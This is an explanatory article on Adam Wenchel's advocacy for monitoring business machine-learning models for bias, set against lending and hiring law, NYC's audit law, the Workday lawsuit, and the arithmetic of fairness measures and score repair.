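# Adam Wenchel on Bias, Fairness and Explainability in Business Machine Learning

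## Wenchel's work at Capital One and Arthur, and the rules for lending and hiring models

Adam Wenchel is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who led machine learning at Capital One, a large US bank, and then co-founded Arthur, which sells software for monitoring AI models. A model is a program that has learned from past data to predict something, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Companies use models in decisions that strongly affect people's lives, such as those on credit, employment or medical care. A model can be accurate overall and still work against one group of people. The more complex models also lack explainability, which means people can't tell which inputs led to a given decision or how much each one contributed.

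Between about 2019 and 2022, Wenchel publicly argued that companies should treat biased and unexplained decisions as an operational risk (the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems). He said they should find and fix such decisions while their models are running. Much of this was already familiar in US banking. The law banned lenders from discriminating and required them to give reasons for refusing a loan, and supervisors expected banks to test the models they relied on.

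### Capital One

Wenchel started in AI in the late 1990s at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, while still an undergraduate at the University of Maryland. The university's *Adventures in AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of his career after that. He worked for several start-ups before launching his own, Anax Security, in 2014, which used AI to detect and block cyberattacks. The company was based in Washington, DC, according to The AI Summit New York. Capital One bought Anax a year later, and Wenchel joined the bank to build machine learning systems for cybersecurity, credit and fraud protection.

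At Capital One, Wenchel started the Center for Machine Learning and became vice president of AI and data innovation. He told Work-Bench (2023), an investor in Arthur, that he had set up the Center with the bank's chief executive and chief information officer and expanded it to nearly 300 people.

Wenchel discussed explanation and bias in *5 Q's for Adam Wenchel, Vice President of AI and Data Innovation*, a December 2017 interview with Joshua New for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. He described his own center at Capital One as an in-house consultancy that helped the rest of the bank build machine learning products and trained its staff. Asked why the bank cared about explainability, he said it was "pushing further into deep learning", which uses neural networks with many layers, and that it was "an imperative" to be able to explain to customers, regulators and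 colleagues how such models reach a decision. He granted that the newer models were "inherently more opaque". He said the bank also had to ensure that the decisions "were made without bias".

When New asked about uses of machine learning, Wenchel said that the bank detected fraud with both supervised techniques, which learn from labelled examples, and unsupervised ones, which look for patterns without labels. He said both could pick out anomalies within milliseconds. His other examples were Second Look, a service that warns customers about duplicate charges; Eno, a chatbot that the bank had made gender-neutral; and internal work on cybersecurity.

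New's last question, on ethics, was what Wenchel had meant when he described bias as both a technology issue and a people issue. Wenchel replied that one has to consider both the models and the experts behind them. He said a team has to anticipate "blind spots" in its models to prevent unconscious bias. He linked this to the bank's culture of inclusion and diversity, and gave it as the reason the bank had a group of experts working on explainable AI. He added that staying within the law was necessary, but that it was "also critical that we simply do the right thing".

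These are an executive's aims, and Wenchel offered no measure of bias or test result to go with them. He also treated explaining a decision and keeping it free of bias as nearly one task. But a lender might accurately explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's neighborhood, and the refusal could still be unfair. The deep learning he described was for fraud, accidental double charges and money laundering. He did not say that the bank was using neural networks to approve or refuse credit, where the duty to give reasons is strictest.

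He appeared publicly for the bank once more in June 2018, on a machine learning podcast. The published summary, TWIML AI's *Data Innovation & AI at Capital One with Adam Wenchel* (2018), lists among the topics fraud detection, money laundering, customer service, back-office automation, the difficulties of applying machine learning in finance, consistent management of the bank's portfolio and the shortage of skilled staff, but not bias or explainability.

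### Arthur

Wenchel told Work-Bench that when he was deploying models for credit decisions, cybersecurity and fraud at Capital One, there were "no available solutions for ML monitoring and explainability", which kept him awake at night. Mike Volpi, a partner at Index Ventures, which led Arthur's early funding, wrote in the firm's *Un-biasing AI Machines* that Wenchel's team had built its own system to monitor the bank's models for bias and other failures. The two accounts are consistent, but both men have a financial stake in Arthur.

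Arthur gives 2018 as its founding year, while the University of Maryland gives 2019, the year it launched publicly. Glover (2019) reported the launch on December 11 in *AI Monitoring Platform Arthur Launches With $3.3M in Seed Funding*.

The lists of founders differ too. Wenchel's launch post, which the investor Homebrew (2019) quoted, named three people on the founding team besides himself: Liz O'Sullivan, a responsible-AI advocate who had worked in commercial AI sales; John Dickerson, who taught machine learning at the University of Maryland; and Priscilla Alexander, a colleague from Capital One. Work-Bench's *Bringing Trust and Transparency To ML*, on the same funding round, lists the same four people. A year later Arthur (2020) listed the co-founders as Wenchel, O'Sullivan, Dickerson and Keegan Hines, without Alexander. Volpi, writing on the day of that announcement, counted Hines among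 the people Wenchel had hired since the first investment. Alexander seems to have been there from the start, and Hines seems to have been given the title of co-founder later. Both came from the Center for Machine Learning, where, according to Arthur AI, Alexander was a director and Hines was director of AI research.

Arthur sold monitoring, which meant continuously measuring a working model's inputs, decisions and errors, and sending alerts when they left set limits. Part of the purpose was to catch drift, a change in the data or in the world that makes a model less accurate after a company has started using it. In its 2020 announcement, Arthur gave the pandemic as an example because it had disrupted many companies' models at once. Arthur also promised data science teams the kind of operational awareness that teams in cybersecurity, Wenchel's former field, already had.

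### How a credit or hiring model reaches a decision

A credit model begins with records of past borrowers. Four researchers, three of them at Capital One's Center for Machine Learning, worked through a small example in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie and colleagues, 2018). They used applications for home equity credit lines that FICO, the credit scoring company, had released for research. The data for each applicant include inputs such as the months since the person's oldest account opened, the percentage of accounts on which the person never fell behind, and the number of credit inquiries in the past six months. The outcome to predict is whether the borrower fell 90 days behind on payments.

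The simplest common method, logistic regression, gives each input a weight. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and turns z into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A neural network also computes probabilities, but it uses layers of intermediate sums, so no single weight belongs to a single input. Modarres and colleagues trained one model of each kind, and both were right 73% of the time on applicants held back from training. Real systems can be much larger. According to Stanford GSB, lenders often base credit scores and decisions on a few dozen variables, while an AI model might use more than 600.

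The probability is the score. The lender picks a cutoff, say a 15% chance of default, and refuses everyone above it. The cutoff is a business choice about how much risk to accept, and moving it changes who gets a loan even if the model stays the same.

Hiring models follow the same steps. The past data may be old résumés or test answers, and the outcome may be whom managers hired or rated highly. The score ranks new applicants, and the cutoff determines who gets an interview. Because the outcome is a human judgment, a model that predicts it well will reproduce any prejudice in it. Credit records have a subtler gap, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it approved them.

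None of the inputs in the FICO data names an applicant's race or sex, but a model can still disadvantage a group through inputs that stand in for those traits. Suppose two applicants have identical finances but live in different zip codes, and more past borrowers in the second zip code defaulted, perhaps because lenders had offered them worse terms. For the first applicant, z is −2.0, which gives a 12% chance of default. The model adds 0.5 to z for the second zip code, which raises the other applicant's chance to 18%. With a cutoff of 15%, only the first applicant gets the loan. If one ethnic group makes up 80% of applicants in the second zip code and only 20% in the first, the extra 0.5 falls mostly on that group.

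The figures are invented, but the worry is common in lending. AI Business' *Capital One's Data Insights Chief on Responsible ML in Finance* gives the example that a model may learn from prejudiced records to refuse loans by zip code. Deleting the zip code may not help much if other inputs carry the same information. Even the age of a person's oldest account, which looks purely financial, tends to rise with the person's age. In the best-known hiring case, Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting program that marked down graduates of women's colleges.

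### What the law and the supervisors expected of a bank

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 similarly forbids discrimination by employers, and separate statutes cover age and disability in employment. A protected group is a group of people who share one of these traits.

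Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as a lender would by adding points for being male. Disparate impact means a worse outcome for a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group, as with the zip code above. Federal credit rules recognized both while Wenchel was at Capital One. By NCLC's account, they had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. The test remained until July 21, 2026, when a new federal rule removed it, though courts may or may not accept that rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

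Jiahao Chen, a research scientist at Capital One, wrote in the bank's *Advancing Greater Fairness and Explainability for AI Across the Banking Industry* that banks want both the inputs to a decision and its outcomes to be fair, and that this is hard to do in practice. One tool for making outcomes fair is a fairness constraint, a numerical condition that a model's decisions must meet across groups, such as similar approval rates.

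Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lenders must also give refused applicants specific reasons, such as "too many recent credit inquiries" rather than "you did not reach our minimum score." A bank can derive such reasons from the weights of a logistic regression model, but Modarres and colleagues noted that there is no clear way to do so with a neural network. They counted this among the reasons the industry had been slow to adopt deep learning for credit. Chen wondered whether a court would accept 294,012 differing coefficients as the reason one applicant got a credit card and another did not. Federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to an explanation, so an employer could use an opaque model with less legal trouble than a bank.

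Wenchel's other two audiences, regulators and colleagues, had their own claim through model risk management. Under this practice, US bank supervisors expect banks to list, test and review every model in use. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set it out in joint guidance in April 2011. A bank was to keep an inventory of its models, have people who had not built a model examine its design and assumptions, and then keep checking the model in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. Senior managers and the board were responsible for all of this. The guidance was in force throughout Wenchel's years at Capital One. A banker who had worked under it would have been familiar with the idea of monitoring a live model, though the reviews were often periodic and the software Arthur later sold ran continuously.

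On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, and the OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, but it is looser. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and Capital One has far more than that. They say the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

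They also excluded generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the guidance, calling them novel and rapidly evolving. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the guidance still covers other AI models. A neural network that scores loan applications is therefore included.

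Supervisors are still interested in banks' use of AI. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the umbrella group of state agencies, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers for examiners. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, described banking regulators as stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. At the federal level, the OCC (2026) has written a framework for examiners who evaluate how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in credit decisions, fraud detection and other ordinary business. It covers extending model risk management to these systems, monitoring their performance and keeping records that an auditor can check.

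## Bias as an operational risk, and the case for outside accountability

Bank supervisors expected banks to keep testing their models after launch. Most other companies had no such supervisor, but Wenchel argued that they needed to keep testing too. His argument is spread across the post that launched Arthur and other sources, mostly interviews about the company's funding. He does not seem to have published a signed opinion article on the subject. The closest is Arthur's *Making AI Work for Even More People*, an unsigned first-person statement on the 2022 funding round. Several of its sentences also appear in Wenchel's interview answers, but it mostly announces the funding and thanks investors, and it makes no argument about bias.

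FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial regulation, recorded a podcast with Wenchel while preparing its research on machine learning in lending. FinRegLab's *Podcasts & Webinars* describes the episode as covering how regulation affects AI lending models and the need for explainability and fairness. Valentine (2022) introduced another podcast with him, *AI in Action E294*, a January 2022 episode about Arthur's origins, product and job openings.

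### Why Wenchel wanted every model monitored

In December 2019, on the day Arthur released its product, Wenchel told TechCrunch that models do well in the lab but that in the real world "there is often a drop-off in performance — in fact, almost always" (*Arthur announces $3.3M seed to monitor machine learning model performance*, 2019). He counted bias among the ways a model in use can go wrong, along with poor performance and decisions that nobody can explain.

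He went further a year later in AlleyWatch's December 2020 interview, *Arthur Raises $15M for its AI Monitoring Solution*. He said the founders had "seen firsthand that algorithmic bias and data drift are unavoidable", so teams needed alerts "before small inaccuracies become million-dollar problems". Arthur's press release that week used nearly the same sentences, so this was the company's prepared wording. Neither text included data on how often models fail or what the failures cost.

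Besides the pandemic, Wenchel cited three public embarrassments. GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, could produce prejudiced text. The other two were failures of face detection at Twitter and Zoom. Users had found that Twitter's automatic photo cropping often favored white faces over Black ones, and that Zoom's virtual background could erase a Black speaker's head.

The pandemic is a good example of drift, since no test in 2019 could have caught it. The face detection failures, by contrast, were probably there from the first day, and a test on a wider range of faces before release might have found them. They show why a company should compare results across groups, but they don't show that bias develops after launch. Users, rather than the companies, made the failures public.

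Wenchel then argued that ordinary software monitoring would miss such failures. He compared Arthur to New Relic and Datadog, whose products warn engineers when a company's systems slow down or crash. Arthur would instead track the model's performance, as Baker (2019) also reported in *Machine Learning Model Performance Company Arthur Raises $3.3 Million*. Wenchel returned to the comparison in September 2022, in AlleyWatch's *Arthur Raises $42M to Ensure Enterprises are Using AI Models*. He said cybersecurity teams, network operators, trading floors and power plants all had their own monitoring tools because each field has "unique failure modes that require an entirely new set of metrics". He said he was "always astounded" by how many models companies had run for 20 years without any monitoring, and mentioned the lack of tools at Capital One.

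Suppose, for example, that a screening program picks 30 of every 100 male applicants and 29 of every 100 female applicants for interviews. The employer then rewrites its job descriptions, and the rate for women falls to 23 of every 100. The program still responds to every request in a fraction of a second and never crashes, so a dashboard like New Relic's shows nothing wrong. The drop would go unnoticed unless someone was counting interviews by sex.

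The head of WhyLabs, a rival firm, said much the same as Wenchel about ordinary software tools in VentureBeat's *ML observability platform WhyLabs raises $10M to monitor models and data*. But the gap was closing, as Amazon had announced a model monitoring tool the week before Arthur's launch and IBM had one too. New Relic itself later added measures of model accuracy, according to APMdigest's *New Relic Extends Full-Stack Observability to ML with Model Performance Monitoring*.

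Wenchel's conclusion, in the 2020 interview, was that any company using AI should have monitoring "in place on day one".

### What a company gains by treating bias this way

Wenchel's comparisons in these interviews amount to treating bias as an operational risk, though he did not use that banking term. People who run a power plant expect faults and pay someone to watch for them, and no one has to prove bad intent by the owners first.

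This is the best thing about his approach. A company can publish a statement of ethical principles without making anyone responsible for it. If bias is treated as a fault in a running system, an engineer gets the alert, a manager has a budget for dealing with it, and both can be asked later what they did. Monitoring is also fast. In the invented case, if 1,000 women apply each month, the drop from 29% to 23% means 60 fewer of them get an interview every month. A yearly review might find the problem after 720 women have lost out, while a monitor could find it within weeks. No regulator or court can work that quickly or change the model the same afternoon.

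Wenchel was also selling the remedy through his company, Arthur. He told AlleyWatch in 2020 that the pandemic had brought "a dramatic increase in demand" and that Arthur's revenue had grown 300% in six months. Two years later, when introducing him, AlleyWatch reported that one financial client had cut operating expenses by $30 million and raised revenue from its models by $100 million. These were presumably the company's own figures, and the article doesn't name the client or explain how they were calculated. Even if accurate, they measure financial gains, not whether the client treated its customers more fairly.

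Operational risk covers only the company's own losses. An applicant whom a model wrongly rejects usually goes away without complaining and costs the company little, so a manager who ranks faults by expected loss may put such rejections near the bottom. In July 2021 the civil rights organization Lawyers' Committee (2021) and its co-signers raised this problem with the federal bank regulators and asked them to define "model risk" to include discriminatory outcomes for consumers as well as financial loss to the bank.

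Wenchel told TechCrunch in 2019 that customers would value "a neutral third party" for monitoring. He meant that Arthur's product worked equally well with Amazon's, IBM's or anyone else's systems. The product was not neutral between a company and the people its models were used to judge, since the company paid for it and received the results.

### O'Neil's case for rules from outside

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made a contrasting argument in *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, published by Cato Unbound in 2017. The essay predates Wenchel's company and is not a reply to him. O'Neil had her own business interest as the founder of a firm that audits algorithms.

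Like Wenchel, O'Neil assumed that a model will be biased unless someone has worked to prevent it, and wanted people to monitor risky models "from the get-go". Her monitor would track a model's errors and how they are distributed across the population.

Wenchel and O'Neil differ on who should decide which errors are worth fixing. O'Neil's example is a program that helps a child protection office choose which phone calls to investigate. If it flags too many families, the office may take a child from innocent parents, and if it flags too few, a child may go on being abused. Somebody has to decide how many mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other. O'Neil thought data scientists should not make that decision, because their job is to turn society's decision into code. At Arthur, the customer decided. Wenchel told TechCrunch in September 2022 that the company had developed ways to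 adjust a model's outputs automatically to meet "whatever fairness constraints the customers want to achieve".

A company that evaluates itself can choose a measure that makes it look good. O'Neil described an Australian welfare program that calculated how much the government had overpaid people. The calculation was based on the wrong assumption that their incomes were steady all year, and the program went from sending 20,000 letters a year to 20,000 a month. Officials who looked only at the money they expected to recover would have thought the program was going very well.

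O'Neil also argued that avoiding discrimination "will generally cut down on profit", and cited research on how much profit a lender gives up under different fairness constraints. In her view, the first company to accept that cost would fall behind its competitors, so few would do it unless the law made all of them. Volpi, Arthur's investor, took the opposite view in Arthur's 2020 announcement: "We believe the future of AI is fairness and better bottom lines."

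Wenchel and O'Neil can both be right about different faults. A lender that turns away people who would have repaid loses their interest payments, so it will make money by correcting the mistake. But if a fairness constraint requires it to approve people it correctly expects to default more often, fairness costs money, and a company that cares only about its own losses has no reason to pay. O'Neil's case for law is strong here, and Wenchel doesn't answer it in his interviews.

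Her essay calls for rules but not outside audits, though the case for rules easily leads to a case for audits. If a company can choose its measure and keep the result private, nobody else can tell whether it is following the rules, so someone independent has to check.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on July 5, 2023, requires outside audits of software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) allows an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice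 before using the tool.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest one. In the invented case above, the ratio for women fell from 29/30, or 0.97, to 23/30, or 0.77. US employers have long used 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold, and a ratio below it may lead federal officials to investigate.

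The city law, however, sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 has to publish that number, but Local Law 144 doesn't require any further action. Other discrimination laws still apply. The employer also largely decides whether it is covered. A tool falls under the law if its score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. An employer could therefore avoid the law by giving the score no more weight than the interview.

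For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12.

These numbers do not mean that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some used no such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check this, so the researchers speak of "null compliance", meaning that a missing report doesn't show whether an employer broke the law.

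Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios under 0.8 for two groups. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but *Null Compliance* presents the evidence as what one would expect if they were.

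In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law. They also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found at least 17 potential problems, whereas the department had found one.

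Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so even those that had tried to comply often seemed to fall short. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consulting firm that offers help with these audits.

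The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to look for violations without relying on complaints.

This is a poor record, but the city barely tested outside accountability. The employer decides whether the law covers it, hires the auditor and can withhold a bad result with little chance of a fine. The record also weakens the case for leaving the matter to companies because, if the auditors are right, some employers measured their own bias, didn't like the results and kept them private.

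### *Mobley v. Workday*

Local Law 144 also does not cover vendors, though most employers rent their screening tools from them. A federal lawsuit in California is testing whether older discrimination laws apply to them. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a large seller of personnel systems. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software and got no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

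In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. It rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found that Workday could plausibly be the employers' "agent", because they had handed it their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

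In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). KCCR's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* reported that applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join.

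Workday has since argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way, HR Dive reported, though the California court took the opposite view in 2017. In April 2026 the case was still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*. In June Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law. Workday had objected that the state's law did not cover people outside California applying for jobs elsewhere, People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reported. By mid-2026 the case against the vendor had survived for more than three years, but no court had decided whether its software discriminated against anyone.

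Discovery can give outsiders access to results that a company did not choose to publish, which New York's law often fails to do. This creates a difficulty for Wenchel's approach, because a company that monitors its models for bias also creates a record that a plaintiff can demand. *Null Compliance* puts an employer's maximum annual fine under the city law at $547,500, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an employer not to measure bias at all.

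If so, not every company will monitor its models for bias just because it is good practice, so the law will have to require it. Outside auditors would still need the data that monitoring collects. New York's rules require them to use a tool's past decisions when there are enough of them, so the company must have kept records of those decisions.

### Language models and agents

Wenchel's attention shifted from bias to generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In Work-Bench's *Founder Spotlight* (2023), he recalled telling his team "we are tearing up the roadmap". The result was Arthur Shield, a filter meant to stop language models from leaking private data, making things up or producing toxic language. Judging by the outline in NVIDIA's *Explainable AI*, a podcast he recorded at a conference in 2024 was mainly about generative AI, with about four minutes on bias. By September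 2026, in AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), he was talking about agents, and said that chief information officers "must now contend with governing and securing this powerful technology".

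## Measuring unfair outcomes and adjusting a model's decisions

Wenchel told TechCrunch in 2022 that Arthur could automatically meet whatever fairness constraints its customers wanted, but he didn't explain the work behind this, which he called "novel IP". His colleagues explained more, and the plainest account comes from Priscilla Alexander, the co-founder who ran Arthur's engineering, in Chivot's interview *5 Q's for Priscilla Alexander, Vice President of Engineering at ArthurAI*.

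### From a gap to an adjustment

The first step is to compare how often a model approves people in each group. This requires only the model's decisions and each person's group, so it works as well on a neural network as on logistic regression. Alexander said that 90 percent of Arthur's metrics did not depend on knowing how a model works inside, and that the platform could compare hundreds or thousands of groups. At the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, 1,000 comparisons would produce about 50 false alarms even if there were no real gaps between groups.

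The team then looks for the inputs that contribute to a gap. In the invented zip code example, the model added 0.5 to the risk total of everyone in the second zip code. If the two zip codes have equal numbers of applicants, 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of everyone else live in the second, so the zip code adds an average of 0.4 to that group's totals and 0.1 to everyone else's. This accounts for 0.3 of the difference between the two averages.

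Next, someone has to choose a fairness constraint and a way of meeting it. Alexander said that software could automate some of the techniques, but people had to decide which to use because each involves a trade-off. The model may become less accurate, or a change that helps one group may hurt another. Afterwards, the company has to keep measuring to make sure the balance holds.

Alexander was more careful here than Wenchel, who mentioned the customer's wishes but not who might lose from them.

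### How Arthur's method changes the scores

Arthur already sold a tool that moved the cutoff, according to *Downstream Fairness* (Nissani, 2023), a post on the company's website. Moving the cutoff can be awkward for a lender that permits only a narrow range of cutoffs or uses one score for several products. Arthur's newer method changes the scores instead, so the results should be fairer wherever the lender sets the cutoff.

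The mathematics is in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022). Four of the six researchers who wrote it, including Dickerson and Hines, had worked at Arthur. The paper applies geometric repair to a model's scores. Feldman and colleagues introduced the technique in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) as a way to alter a model's inputs.

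The method first ranks people within their own group. It then takes the score at the same rank in each group and averages the two, weighting each by that group's share of all applicants. Suppose group A has 1,000 applicants and group B has 500, and the score is the estimated chance of repaying. An applicant in B who outranks 70% of B has a score of 0.50, while the applicant at the same rank in A has 0.65. The fully repaired score for both is:

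(2/3 × 0.65) + (1/3 × 0.50) = 0.60

After a full repair, the two groups have the same spread of scores, so any cutoff approves the same share of each. Researchers call this demographic parity. A company that wants a smaller change can go part of the way:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × fully repaired score

λ sets how much of the repair is applied, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. With λ = 0.5, the score of the applicant in B rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the score of the one in A falls from 0.65 to 0.625. According to PyPI's *Downstream Fairness*, Arthur's free software stores the full adjustments in a table (here +0.10 for B and −0.05 for A) and multiplies them by λ before adding them to new applicants' scores.

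Partial repair is useful for other measures of fairness. Equal opportunity means that a model approves the same share of each group's deserving applicants, such as those who would repay. Equalized odds also requires that it wrongly approve the same share of each group's other applicants. For either measure, the software averages the gap between the groups over many cutoffs and searches for the λ that minimizes this average. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proved that the average gap is a convex function of λ, so any minimum the search finds is the lowest one.

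They tested the method on two sets of US income data by predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. On the data split by race, the average gap in equal opportunity fell from 22 percentage points to 2.5, and the worst gap at any cutoff fell from 43 points to 7. The model's ability to rank people correctly, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell slightly from 0.834 to 0.816. On the data split by sex, the equal opportunity gap fell from 6.5 points to 1.4, but the equalized odds gap barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.2.

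These are good results on a standard benchmark, but neither dataset involved loans or hiring. The researchers also knew everyone's true income, whereas a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and equal opportunity depends on that information. Nissani wrote that the method achieves these definitions of fairness with the least possible loss of accuracy. But the proof covers only approval rates, and it measures how far the new scores move from the original model's scores, which may themselves be wrong.

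Nissani announced the public code in May 2023, and Arthur has since archived it on GitHub.

### A perfect model that fails the four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold for the ratio between two groups' selection rates, called the four-fifths rule, comes from 1978 federal hiring guidelines. Analysts often also use it for lending. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* treats it as the legal threshold, though it is only a rule of thumb.

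Now suppose that 800 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 300 of the 500 in group B would repay a loan. A model that made no mistakes would approve exactly those people. Its approval rates would be 80% for group A and 60% for group B, a ratio of 0.75, so it would fail the four-fifths rule.

To reach 0.8, the lender can raise B's approval rate to 64%, which means lending to 20 people who will default. Or it can lower A's rate to 75% by refusing 50 people who would have repaid. It could also combine the two, but every option adds errors. Full demographic parity would require making 100 bad loans in B or refusing 200 people in A who would have repaid.

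A ratio of 0.75 would not by itself make the lender liable for disparate impact. The lender could argue that the model serves a legitimate business need because it predicts repayment. People in B may still default more often because of unfair treatment, such as worse terms from past lenders or lower pay from employers.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Real models make mistakes, which bring the other measures of fairness into conflict. Suppose that in both groups, a less accurate model approves 90% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. This model satisfies equalized odds.

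| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 270 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 80 | 30 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 160 | 160 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% |
| Share of approved who repay | 95% | 87% |

The ratio of approval rates is now 0.82, so this model passes the four-fifths rule that the perfect one failed. Its errors have brought the two groups' approval rates closer together. But 5% of approved borrowers in A now default, compared with 13% in B, so the model violates predictive parity, the requirement that approved people in each group repay equally often.

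No amount of tuning can fix this while the groups repay at different rates. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic:

odds that an approved person repays = (odds that anyone in the group repays) × (share of good applicants approved ÷ share of bad applicants approved)

For A this is 4 × 4.5 = 18, and for B it is 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75. Equalized odds makes the last term, 4.5, the same for both groups, so the results can match only if the groups' repayment rates match.

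Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a conflict of this kind for risk scores in 2016, and Chouldechova independently proved a similar result. The Oxford economist Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, gives a simplified proof that also covers refused applicants. If both groups have the same error rates, and approvals and refusals are equally reliable in both, then the groups must have the same underlying repayment rate. The exception is perfect prediction, as in the example above, where there are no errors.

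The proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Both claims were correct, but COMPAS could not have met both the developer's standard and ProPublica's, because the recorded rates of reoffending differed by race. The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, points out that the academic argument over which standard mattered made little difference to the public, who found the racial gap damning enough.

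### Whether the customer should choose

Because the measures conflict, Arthur could not have built a product that satisfied all of them, so Wenchel had some reason to leave the choice to customers. The right constraint also depends on the use. Alexander noted that hospitals often need to use a patient's sex because it affects the risk of disease, while lenders generally may not use it.

But the customer's interests can differ sharply from those of the people the model judges. Suppose the lender in the example earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. Approving 20 more people in group B would cost it $100,000, while refusing 50 good applicants in group A would cost $50,000. A lender that wanted only to pass the four-fifths rule at the lowest cost would refuse the 50, which would improve its ratio without giving anyone else in group B a loan.

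Automatic adjustment can make a model meet a constraint even if the constraint is a bad one. The customer can also choose the measure that makes its model look best, which was O'Neil's worry about companies that evaluate themselves. For example, the lender with the less accurate model could truthfully report equal error rates and a ratio above 0.8, even though it refuses 10% of good applicants in each group and approves group B much less often.

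### When the adjustment is itself discrimination

Geometric repair requires data on each applicant's group and adds or subtracts points based on that group. In the example, two applicants with the same original score could get different decisions because one belonged to group A and the other to group B. This is very close to the definition of disparate treatment. Nissani's post uses loans to explain the method, but the only limitation it lists is the need for enough data.

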